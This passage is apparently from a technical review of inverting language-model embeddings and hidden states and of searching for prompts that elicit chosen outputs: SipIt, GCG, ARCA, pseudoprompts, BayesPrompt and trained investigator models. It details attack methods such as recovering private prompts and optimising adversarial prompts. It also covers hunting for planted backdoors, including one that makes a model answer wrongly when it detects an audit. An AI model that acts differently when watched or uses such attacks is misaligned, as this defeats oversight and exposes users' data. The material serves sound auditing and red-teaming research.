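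*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who only ever receives noisy vectors, even for texts of their own choosing. This is a particular problem for vec2text, because the difference between the target and the guess then includes noise from both. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

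Their solution is to train a network h to clean each vector before the inverter uses it. The usual way to train one would be to compare its output with the clean vector, which the attacker doesn't have. But for Gaussian noise of known size σ, a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the expected squared error without it:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is the noisy vector, d is the number of entries in it, and div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. If h returns the vector unchanged, the first term is zero and the divergence is d, so the estimate is dσ², the expected squared size of the noise. To lower the estimate, the network must copy less of the noise to its output while keeping that output close to y.

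On GTR-base, an inverter trained on noisy vectors had a BLEU score of 19. Adding a network to clean the vectors, and training it together with the inverter, raised the score to 49, compared with 63 without noise. On toxic prompts not used in training, the score rose from 21 to 72.

Zhang and colleagues found that the same amount of noise barely affected ZSinvert, with a token F1 of 54 on GTR-base, but Wang and colleagues measured only 15. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker embed guesses without noise, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

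Another defence is to round the numbers in the embedding. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in eight bits, which cut vec2text's BLEU score on one collection from 59 to 19 and left search quality unchanged. A vector of 768 eight-bit numbers holds 6,144 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need at most about 480 bits. The information therefore probably survives the rounding, and an inverter trained on rounded vectors might recover much more of the text.

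### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Embedding models are separate from the target model. For the target's own hidden states there is a mathematical result, from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. The theorem is that, with probability one,

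s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length. It assumes that:

- the model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
- all its components are *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point a power series describes them exactly (the common GELU function qualifies, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner, doesn't);
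- its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between zero and one.

The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume. With a single weight θ, for example, θ² − 2 is zero at only two points, and a number drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of equaling either.

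One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ and copies it into the last hidden state. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is still zero.

The same argument against collisions applies after training, because the weights still have a continuous distribution after each gradient step. A step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it doesn't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, except on a set of zero volume.

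Someone can still build a model that has collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between two hidden states. A gap of 10⁻⁵⁰ would satisfy it but be too small to help recover a prompt.

The researchers therefore measured the gaps in six models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the last hidden states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below a millionth. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart in the final layer, though only 0.001 apart in the first.

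They then took the ten texts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collision. For Gemma 3 1B this gave 343 billion pairs, counting only pairs that share an opening and differ in the last token. The last token has the most direct effect on the last hidden state, so long prompts that differ in a single early word would be a harder test.

### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

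Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on possible first tokens until one gives the observed hidden state at position one. Keep that token.
2. Add possible second tokens after it until one gives the observed state at position two.
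3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt needs at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. It usually needs far fewer, because it uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try first. The target model only runs forward checks and supplies gradients. SipIt has no inverse model, and the target doesn't generate guesses, so this isn't self-inversion.

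On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random strings, so SipIt doesn't depend on the text making sense.

The theorem is about one hidden state, but SipIt needs the hidden state at every token, so that each new state leaves only one unknown token to find. Nikolaou and colleagues say exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

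### Recovery by gradients and a sign of failure

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies a slower method that reveals more about how recovery goes wrong. Like SipIt, it works from left to right and uses a hidden state for every position. But at each position it first searches for any vector that reproduces the observed state when used in place of a token embedding. It then tests the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. If none of them reproduces the state, it picks the nearest one and moves on.

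They tested GPT-2 small on ten-token prompts from web text. With up to 1,000 gradient steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the extra candidates, but the extra steps alone raised recovery to about 84%. Ten thousand candidates is also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which brings the more accurate version closer to trying every token.

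SipIt recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate gradient version recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The slower method's advantage is that its failures are easy to detect. After choosing a token, it runs the model and measures how far the new hidden state is from the observed one. When every token is right, the total error stays around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token makes the error jump, and the error keeps growing because every later hidden state depends on that token. By the end of the prompt, the totals for successful and failed recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

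An attacker or auditor can therefore tell whether a recovery worked, and where it first went wrong, without knowing the original text. SipIt could use the same signal, because it would find no matching token if the recovery had gone wrong.

Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the vector can produce the wrong token. Names, numbers and technical terms were easier to recover. The overall success rate may therefore understate the risk to private details.

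### Three meanings of "invertible"

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". In the strict sense, a function is invertible if every possible output comes from exactly one input. In a weaker sense, it is invertible if the inputs in some finite collection all have different outputs. In the practical sense, it is invertible if someone can find a way to recover the inputs from the outputs with a reasonable amount of computing, which Badger limits to about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

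Badger argues that language models aren't strictly invertible because many of their components can turn different vectors into the same vector. If the inputs can be any vectors, a search may find an input that gives the right output but looks nothing like the original. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the answer is unique because the inputs are restricted to sequences of real tokens. There are finitely many of those sequences, while the possible vectors form a continuum.

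The two papers differ most in their practical implications. Badger froze several language models and trained a decoder to rebuild the text from the last hidden state alone. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder got 34.8% of tokens right for 16-token texts, 11.2% for 64 tokens and 5.3% for 512. With a small untrained transformer, the figure at 512 tokens was 4.7%, so at that length the trained model's last state held hardly any more information that the decoder could use.

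Badger concludes that these vectors contain little information about the input. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that they contain all of it, and that a failed inversion doesn't show that information is missing. Both sets of results make sense if early words change the last hidden state only very slightly. The changes would then be enough to tell two prompts apart in exact arithmetic, but too small for a decoder to learn to use. Badger's results don't rule out that a better decoder could recover the text. A vector of this kind can store text in a recoverable form, since models that Badger trained specifically to reproduce their input recovered over 95% of the tokens in 256-token inputs.

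### What rounding changes

The theorem treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round them, which makes collisions unavoidable for long prompts. The last hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it adds about 17 bits to the number of possible prompts. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so this is little evidence about whether two ordinary documents would ever collide.

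Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with weights rounded to four or eight bits and again found no collisions. They report that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between hidden states, but by their own figures it rose by only 54% and 79% in two of the three models they compared at four bits. Larger distances don't necessarily mean better separation, because rounding the weights may make all the vectors longer.

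SipIt also recovered every token of ten-token prompts from four-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, if the attacker runs the same rounded model, the rounding affects the observed and recomputed hidden states equally and causes no mismatch. Rounding the hidden states themselves, or adding noise to them, obstructs the attack more directly. SipIt is still sure to succeed if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would give, because the right token is then always the closest match.

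### From hidden states to outputs

Even if each prompt has a unique hidden state, different hidden states can lead to the same text. The theorem therefore doesn't make it any easier to recover a prompt from a screenshot of the answer.

SipIt also doesn't help a developer find a prompt for an output that the model has never produced, because it needs hidden states from a run that used the prompt. The developer could run the model on the unwanted sentence alone, but SipIt would then return only that sentence, since the hidden states would contain no information about a prompt.

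The developer also can't invent a hidden state that leads to the sentence and invert that, because almost every possible vector belongs to no prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern models are almost always *surjective*, which means that every possible output has some input that produces it. But those inputs are arbitrary vectors, which may not match any sequence of tokens. Injectivity guarantees that at most one prompt produces a given hidden state, but elicitation needs at least one prompt that produces the chosen output, and injectivity doesn't show that such a prompt exists or how to find it.

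## Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen output

In its plainest form, eliciting a chosen output y means finding

x̂ = arg maxₓ P(y|x)

which is the prompt that gives y the highest probability. Scoring a candidate takes only one run, so the hard part is deciding which candidates to score.

### How gradients narrow the search

One approach is to start with random tokens and improve them one at a time. But with a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every single-token swap would take 500,000 model runs to make one improvement.

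Gradients give a cheap estimate of which swaps are worth testing. After a run on the current prompt, one backward pass through the network gives a vector gᵢ for each position i. It describes how log P(y|x) would change if the embedding at that position moved slightly. If the current token has the embedding e and a possible replacement has the embedding e′, the predicted gain from the swap is

(e′ − e) · gᵢ

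The software can compute this estimate for every token at every position in one multiplication. The estimate is rough because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore uses it to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on prompts made with them to get their true scores.

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a version that works as follows:

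1. Start with a prompt of ten tokens.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 replacements with the highest predicted gain.
3. Pick 256 swaps at random from the 2,560 on the shortlist and run the model on each resulting prompt.
4. Keep the prompt that gives y the highest probability.
5. Repeat up to 50 times.

Each round takes about 256 runs instead of 500,000, but the search is still slow. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it used about 600 GPU hours to find roughly 2,500 usable prompts, or about 15 minutes per prompt. It also starts over for every output, which is one reason to train a model to propose prompts instead.

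Researchers still use GCG to test newer models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses it to check whether a typed system prompt can bring back an unwanted trait that training was meant to remove. Because a tokeniser may split typed text into different tokens from those the search found, the search allowed only prompts that keep the same tokens when typed. The search brought the trait back in Gemma and OLMo models but not in Qwen models. The Qwen result is weak evidence of safety, since the same search had a clear effect on comparison models in only four of six tests.

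### ARCA and the search for failures before deployment

The idea of using such a search to audit a model before release is slightly older than GCG. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, proposed it along with an algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent). A developer often can't name the exact sentence to look for, so ARCA can search for the output as well as the prompt. The developer writes a score φ(x, y) for the kind of pair that would count as a failure, such as a French prompt with an English answer. ARCA then tries to maximise

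φ(x, y) + λ log P(y|x)

The second term, with weight λ, favours outputs that the model would produce. If P(y|x) is above one half, every token of y has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will produce y.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. The gradient at an output token reflects only the token's effect on later tokens, not its own probability, so it is zero for the last output token. ARCA therefore takes the token's own probability directly from the forward pass and uses gradients to estimate its effect on later tokens. It also averages gradients taken at several random tokens, which seems to give better estimates for replacements that are far from the current token.

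Jones and colleagues first tested ARCA on fixed outputs, toxic comments of one to three tokens, and banned prompts that shared any token with the output. On a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, ARCA found prompts for three-token comments 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method, and 4% for GBDA, which searches over mixtures of tokens. These figures exclude comments for which no method ever found a prompt. With those comments included, each method failed more than half the time on three-token comments, and the experiment can't show how many of the failures occurred because no allowed prompt would have worked.

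Some of the prompts exposed ordinary mistakes. For example, "Oklahoma Senator" led GPT-2 to name John Cornyn, a senator from Texas. ARCA also found harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions when it searched for both the prompt and the output, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues had to score toxicity word by word in this test because, when they used a neural toxicity classifier, the search exploited the classifier's errors instead of finding toxic text.

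The models had no safety training and the outputs were very short, so these success rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that ARCA can't prove that a failure doesn't exist.

### Why the winning prompts are gibberish

The objective P(y|x) leaves out the prior P(x), so a search will choose a jumble of tokens over an English question if the jumble scores even slightly higher. Jumbles are also far more numerous. Suppose that 10²⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings are readable, and that only one string in 10²⁵ gives y a higher probability than the best readable question does. About 10²² strings would then score higher than that question, a hundred times the number of readable strings.

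Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that a pseudoprompt can imitate a real prompt closely. They drew 100 answers to each of 100 instructions from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and used GCG to find a prompt that made all the answers as probable as possible:

x̂ = arg maxₓ Σᵢ log P(yᵢ|x)

With enough answers, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers to the original prompt and to the new one. The new prompt therefore has to reproduce the whole range of answers, whereas ordinary elicitation has to produce only one.

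One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 read the 100 answers and guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. The pseudoprompt looked like nonsense but had a divergence of only 3.7. It contained the words "aerate soil" and "ways", along with "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess left out the number, so it would probably produce longer lists.

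When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, it ended up closer to the original than that guess 92% of the time, which is unsurprising because the search was designed to improve the guess. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4 only 54% of the time. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the prompts more readable but usually moved their answers further from the original ones.

The pseudoprompts also worked on other models. When Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to Google's Gemini Pro, GPT-4 gave 75 of the responses its top score for answering the original prompt. The number was 62 for GPT-4's own responses and 36 for those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. But these searches had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so any keywords left from those guesses could explain much of the transfer.

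### What makes a pseudoprompt work

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested which tokens in a pseudoprompt mattered. For Pythia-6.9B, they collected 208 passages from Wikipedia, each paired with a ten-token pseudoprompt that led to exactly the same short continuation. About a fifth of the pseudoprompt tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. GCG has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some of the tokens it chooses are padding.

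The last token was almost always necessary. It usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation, even when the rest of the prompt was a jumble. Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords, which could be replaced only by a few tokens of similar meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one pseudoprompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

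The same edits had similar effects on the original Wikipedia passages. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in those passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. They conclude that pseudoprompts work through the same mechanisms as ordinary text. That fits their evidence, though the pseudoprompts are more than lists of keywords, since word order still mattered. For their one instruction-trained model, only 27% of pseudoprompts had a token they could delete without changing the continuation, compared with 73% for Pythia-6.9B.

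Pseudoprompts remain easy to tell apart from ordinary text. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that they contain more tokens that are rare in the training data. A simple classifier could also identify them with high accuracy from a few values in a model's hidden states.

For a developer, then, a pseudoprompt can offer clues about which words bring on an output, even if no user would ever send it.

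### Sampling prompts from the posterior

Nando Tezoh and colleagues, whose method is BayesPrompt, put the missing prior back. By Bayes' rule, the most probable prompt given y is the one that maximises

log P(y|x) + log P(x)

Even with the second term added, GCG still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) describe a likely reason in *ContextBench*. Turning gibberish into a fluent sentence can take several coordinated changes, and a search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck because none of those changes helps by itself.

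BayesPrompt samples from the posterior instead of looking for its single highest point. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps a current prompt x, proposes an edited prompt x′, and accepts the edit with probability

min( 1, [P(y|x′) P(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [P(y|x) P(x) Q(x′|x)] )

Q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current prompt is x, and the two Q terms correct for edits that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other. If the algorithm rejects the edit, it keeps x for another step. P(y) cancels out, so the algorithm doesn't have to sum over all possible prompts.

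In the three-prompt example from the start of the report, with equal Q terms, the algorithm would always accept a move from A to B and would accept a move from B to A 45% of the time. Over a long run it would spend 69% of its steps on B, which is B's posterior probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gives the conditions for this convergence. The edits must be able to turn any prompt into any other, and the sequence must not return to the same prompt at fixed intervals. The theorem guarantees convergence only over a long enough run, without specifying how long.

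BayesPrompt replaces one or two tokens in 60% of its proposals, deletes a token in 20% and inserts a token in the other 20%. It draws new tokens either from the forward model, based on the words to the left, or from a reverse model, based on the words to the right and the answer. When the forward model proposes a single replacement, that token's probability appears in both P(x′) and Q(x′|x) and cancels. The decision to accept the proposal then depends only on how well the rest of the question and the answer follow from the new token.

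Suppose the current question is "who won the most tennis titles", and the model gives the answer "Roger Federer" a probability of 0.2. Changing "tennis" to "golf" leaves an equally natural question but might lower that probability to 0.0001, so the algorithm would accept the change about once in 2,000 attempts. Changing "titles" to "tournaments" might lower it only to 0.15, so the algorithm would accept that change three times in four.

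A sampler that started with gibberish could take a very long time to reach a sensible question, so the reverse model generates the first question and the edits start from there.

### How good the sampled prompts are

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on 371 pairs of trivia questions and answers, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on similar pairs. Each method received an answer and proposed a question. A language-model judge then chose the question most likely to lead naturally to that answer. It chose BayesPrompt's question 329 times, compared with 23 times for gradient descent on the embeddings, 13 for plain GCG, and 6 for GCG with the prior term.

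The margin mostly shows that BayesPrompt's questions are readable. The judge's instructions put the most weight on relevance to the answer, but they also included naturalness and non-English characters as criteria, which counts heavily against gibberish. The comparison was also uneven, because the other three methods started from random tokens while BayesPrompt started from the reverse model's question. When GCG with the prior term started from that same question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer. The researchers don't report the judge's verdict on that version, or on the reverse model's first question without any sampling.

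The "Roger Federer" example suggests that the result depends heavily on the question the search starts from. The original question asked who had the most Wimbledon singles titles. BayesPrompt ended with "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". From the same start, gradient descent ended with "who won the world's men singles player in tennis?", and GCG with the prior term produced a similar question. All three begin with "who won the world's", so the reverse model probably wrote that opening and the later edits didn't change it. All three also lead the model to answer "Roger Federer". None mentions Wimbledon, but nothing in the answer distinguishes Wimbledon from his other tennis achievements.

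Many of the other examples fail the forward check. Nando Tezoh and colleagues show BayesPrompt's results for 13 questions, and only two of the sampled prompts make the model give the target answer. For the year Texas joined the United States, BayesPrompt proposed "when did the t book first be around", and the model answered "around 1960". Plain GCG did no better, also reaching the target only twice. The examples may not be representative, and the researchers give no success rate for all 371.

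A prompt can fail the forward check even when the sampler is working correctly. The posterior includes common questions that only occasionally lead to the answer, like prompt A in the three-prompt example. The fluency of a ten-token question can also vary much more than the probability of a short answer, so the sampler may accept an edit that makes the question more ordinary even if it makes the answer less likely. Such prompts can be reasonable results for prompt recovery, but a developer who needs a prompt that reliably produces the output would have to reject most of them.

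It is also unclear whether the sampler explores the posterior properly. It accepts only about 2% of proposed edits, so 1,000 steps would change the question about 20 times. The low rate could mean that the sampler is stuck near its starting point, though Nando Tezoh and colleagues take it as a sign that the search starts among good questions and makes small, precise improvements. They found that proposals from the forward and reverse models led to about the same average probability, but all the runs started from the reverse model's questions. Starting several runs from very different questions about the same answer would be a better test.

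The BayesPrompt experiments kept only the last question from each run. This makes sense for comparing BayesPrompt with methods that return a single prompt, but it doesn't test the method's main theoretical advantage, which is that it can draw a set of samples. A set could show, for instance, that 70% of the likely questions behind "Roger Federer" concern Wimbledon, which a single sample can't show.

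### Readable prompts and hidden triggers

A readable prompt does not necessarily explain the output. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent system prompts with no apparent connection to the task, using word filters to remove obvious hints. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 73% accuracy over seven benchmarks with these prompts, and 68% with prompts that another method had optimised for each task. Other seemingly irrelevant prompts made models favour the first option or give even numbers.

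Some of these prompts were more relevant than the name suggests. Batorski and colleagues asked for prompts on themes of primacy to make models choose the first option, and on themes of misdirection to get wrong answers. Even so, a prior that rewards fluent text wouldn't rule out such prompts, and a developer who found one could easily misunderstand why it worked.

Graham and colleagues tested searches on models with planted triggers. One model answered science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the password "flower". GCG recovered that password in 2.5% of attempts, and EPO (evolutionary prompt optimisation), a version with a fluency penalty, recovered it in 5.1%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the model, so changing one token at a time doesn't show whether the search is getting closer.

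The search did much better with a more informative target. Another model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it. EPO could not find that trigger from the wrong answers alone, so Graham and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise the trigger in the model's hidden states, and had EPO maximise the detector's output. Nearly all the resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly. However, training the detector required examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

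### Training a model to have informative gradients

All these methods leave the target model unchanged. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) instead train a model so that its gradients help identify its input. They hoped this would make the model easier to invert and harder to manipulate with pseudoprompts.

Inverse Language Modeling (ILM) takes the gradient of the next-token loss at each input embedding as well as at the weights. The gradient at an embedding has as many numbers as a hidden state, so the model's final matrix can turn it into probabilities for tokens. ILM adds a second loss for failing to identify the real input token:

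total loss = next-token loss + 2 × input-token loss

In one form of self-inversion, the user puts a placeholder in front of a text, computes the gradient there, and uses it to identify likely previous tokens. Repeating this builds the earlier text from right to left.

Gabrielli and colleagues tried several versions on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of just 2,048 tokens, trained on children's stories. The versions differ in which input tokens the model must identify, and in whether it uses the gradient alone or the token's embedding minus the gradient. The table compares ordinary training with three of these versions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average next-token loss, so a lower value means the model predicts the next token better.

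| Training | Token F1 of recovered text | GCG success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| ILM, every token, embedding minus gradient | 21.2 | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| ILM, masked tokens, gradient alone | 2.8 | 0.8% | 5.79 |
| ILM, first token, gradient alone | 10.7 | 85.0% | 8.41 |

The best version barely improved inversion, possibly because its training task was too easy. The calculation included the real token's embedding, and this model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so that embedding alone could largely reveal the answer. At test time the real token was missing, and a simple model of word pairs supplied a starting guess.

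The same version lowered GCG's success rate by 13 percentage points with little loss in ordinary prediction. The gain is modest and comes from a tiny model, so it may not carry over to a chatbot.

The 0.8% success rate is much more striking, but that version was very poor at inversion, so a better grasp of its input probably doesn't explain it. Gabrielli and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the training, and say it needs further investigation. ILM changes the gradients that GCG depends on, so the training may have made them useless for the search while leaving the pseudoprompts in place. A search that doesn't use gradients would help settle this, but Gabrielli and colleagues report only GCG attacks on the language model.

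## Training an investigator model to propose prompts

GCG and BayesPrompt start a new search for every output and reuse nothing from earlier searches. *Amortisation* spreads the computation over many outputs. A developer trains one inverse model on a large collection of outputs, then needs only a few proposals from it for each new output and runs a forward check on each proposal. Li and colleagues call a model trained this way an *investigator model*.

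By a rough count, the investigator needs fewer runs of the target than GCG once there are more than about 120 outputs to invert. In one test, Li and colleagues had the target continue a million prompts and then score about 500,000 proposals, for a total of about 1.5 million runs. GCG, as Rakotonirina and colleagues ran it, uses up to 12,800 runs for a single output. This comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the investigator itself.

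### Why equal weights give the posterior

Training the investigator q(x|y) means maximising, on average over its own proposals, the objective from the start of the report, whose terms reward elicitation, variety and fluency:

log P(y|x) − β₁ log q(x|y) + β₂ log P(x)

When both weights are one, Bayes' rule turns log P(y|x) + log P(x) into log P(x|y) + log P(y), and the expression becomes

log P(y) − log [ q(x|y) / P(x|y) ]

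The investigator cannot change log P(y). The other logarithm averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, so the best possible investigator matches the posterior exactly.

With other positive weights, the best investigator is

q(x|y) ∝ P(y|x)^(1/β₁) · P(x)^(β₂/β₁)

Li and colleagues describe their aim as imitating the posterior, but in the test just mentioned they set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which raises the likelihood to the power 1.67 and the prior to the power 0.17. In the three-prompt example from the start of the report, an ideal investigator with these weights would propose the gibberish prompt C 82% of the time, B 18% and A 0.2%. The posterior probabilities are 0.3% for C, 69% for B and 31% for A. The weights suit elicitation, but the proposals would be a poor guide to what somebody actually typed.

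A real investigator doesn't reach this optimum. It starts as a pretrained language model, so it tends to keep writing readable text. Li and colleagues count this tendency as an extra, built-in pressure towards fluency.

### Swapped pairs, then preferences

Li and colleagues first take prompts from a large collection, have the target model answer each one with greedy decoding, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. A perfect learner would end this stage with the posterior distribution over prompts given an answer, with the collection of prompts as its prior. If the prompts come from real conversations, this prior is probably closer to what users ask than the probability the target assigns to the prompt text. After this stage, the investigator's prompts are usually on the right subject but often fail to produce the exact output.

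The second stage is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. It works as follows:

1. Show the investigator an output y and sample several prompts from it.
2. Have the target compute P(y|x) for each prompt.
3. Pair the prompts up, and label the one with the higher P(y|x) as the better of the two.
4. Train the investigator to favour the better prompt in each pair.

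If x⁺ is the better prompt, x⁻ the worse one, and q₀ the investigator as it was before this stage, the training maximises the average of

log σ( β log [q(x⁺|y) / q₀(x⁺|y)] − β log [q(x⁻|y) / q₀(x⁻|y)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between zero and one. The expression grows as the investigator raises the probability of x⁺ from its old value by a larger factor than that of x⁻. A larger β keeps the investigator closer to q₀.

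Li and colleagues show that DPO approximately maximises their objective with β₁ and β₂ both equal to β. The proof assumes that q₀ is the prior P(x), but in their algorithm q₀ is the investigator from the first stage, which has already learned to use the output y. DPO then counts the evidence from y a second time, which pushes the investigator further from recovering the original prompt and towards finding prompts that elicit y.

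### Collapse into "repeat after me"

The training runs that settled on "repeat after me" did so during the DPO stage. Language models tend to repeat text they are given, so asking for repetition works for nearly any output and wins most comparisons. Once most of the sampled prompts are requests to repeat, most pairs contain two such requests, and the investigator has little chance to learn anything else. Too many rounds of DPO caused a different failure, in which the investigator became much worse at elicitation and began to produce gibberish.

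To get more variety, Li and colleagues train a series of investigators and penalise each one for repeating its predecessors. In round i, the reward for a prompt is

log P(y|x) − λ log q̄(x|y)

where q̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ is β₁ − β₂. Suppose a request to repeat gives y a log-probability of −10, while a natural lead-in gives it −30. If q̄ gives the request a log-probability of −20 and the lead-in −100, then with λ at 0.5 the request scores 0 and the lead-in scores 20. The new investigator learns the lead-in, and joins the average before the next round.

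This is a version of the *Frank–Wolfe* algorithm, a 1956 method that replaces the difficult part of an objective with a linear approximation, solves the easier problem, and mixes the solution into the current answer. Here the difficult part is the reward for variety, and its approximation is the penalty on prompts that were already likely in earlier rounds.

One test output was a passage about the red panda that began mid-sentence with the animal's length and weight. The DPO investigator proposed a prompt that copied most of the passage. The prompt from the second round resembled a fact sheet that listed the animal's size and broke off at "(2-3 ft." The prompt from the third round was an invented news report that broke off in the same way. Both later prompts made it natural for the target model to continue with measurements.

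### A test with known prefixes

To measure each stage, Li and colleagues used 64-token passages from web pages as prompts for the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. The investigator, which started from the same model, received only the continuations and had to propose prompts that would produce them. It had trained on a million other prompt–continuation pairs, and its DPO and Frank–Wolfe rounds used 25,000 continuations without their prompts. The table gives the results on 4,096 test strings. The elicitation score is the log-probability of the continuation. The first column averages it over all proposals, and the second over the best of 25. Higher entropy means more varied wording.

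| Investigator | Average elicitation | Best of 25 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

These scores are probably averages per token. Otherwise the first row would mean that a prompt on roughly the right subject could give an entire passage a 43% chance of appearing word for word. If so, the typical probability of each token under the best of 25 proposals rose from 0.43 after the first stage to 0.59 with all four rounds.

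DPO improved elicitation but cut the entropy by more than half. The later rounds restored the variety, but elicitation dropped sharply at first, and round 2 has the highest entropy and the worst elicitation scores. High entropy is not valuable by itself, since an investigator that wrote random words would also have it. The combined investigator's average score and entropy are just the averages of the four rounds. Its advantage is in the best of 25, because when one strategy fails to elicit an output, another may succeed.

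Li and colleagues set out to find openings that work at least as well as the originals, but they give no score for the originals in these results. So the table shows which stage works best, but not how close any stage came to that goal. In a longer run of nine rounds, the scores improved little after the first few.

### From a described behaviour to a prompt

Developers more often have a description of a bad behaviour than the exact wording of a response that shows it. Li and colleagues turn the description into a question about the response and a target answer. For example, the question might be whether the response supports a certain false claim, with "yes" as the target answer. A second language model, the *verifier*, reads a response and assigns a probability to the target answer.

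The search then uses two trained models in sequence. The first takes the description and writes a response that should satisfy the verifier. The second writes a prompt for that response, exactly as in the string test. To train the first model, Li and colleagues collected ordinary responses from the target, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write a question about each, and recorded the verifier's answer. They trained the model to generate the response from the question and answer, then put it through the same DPO and Frank–Wolfe rounds, with the verifier's probability as the reward.

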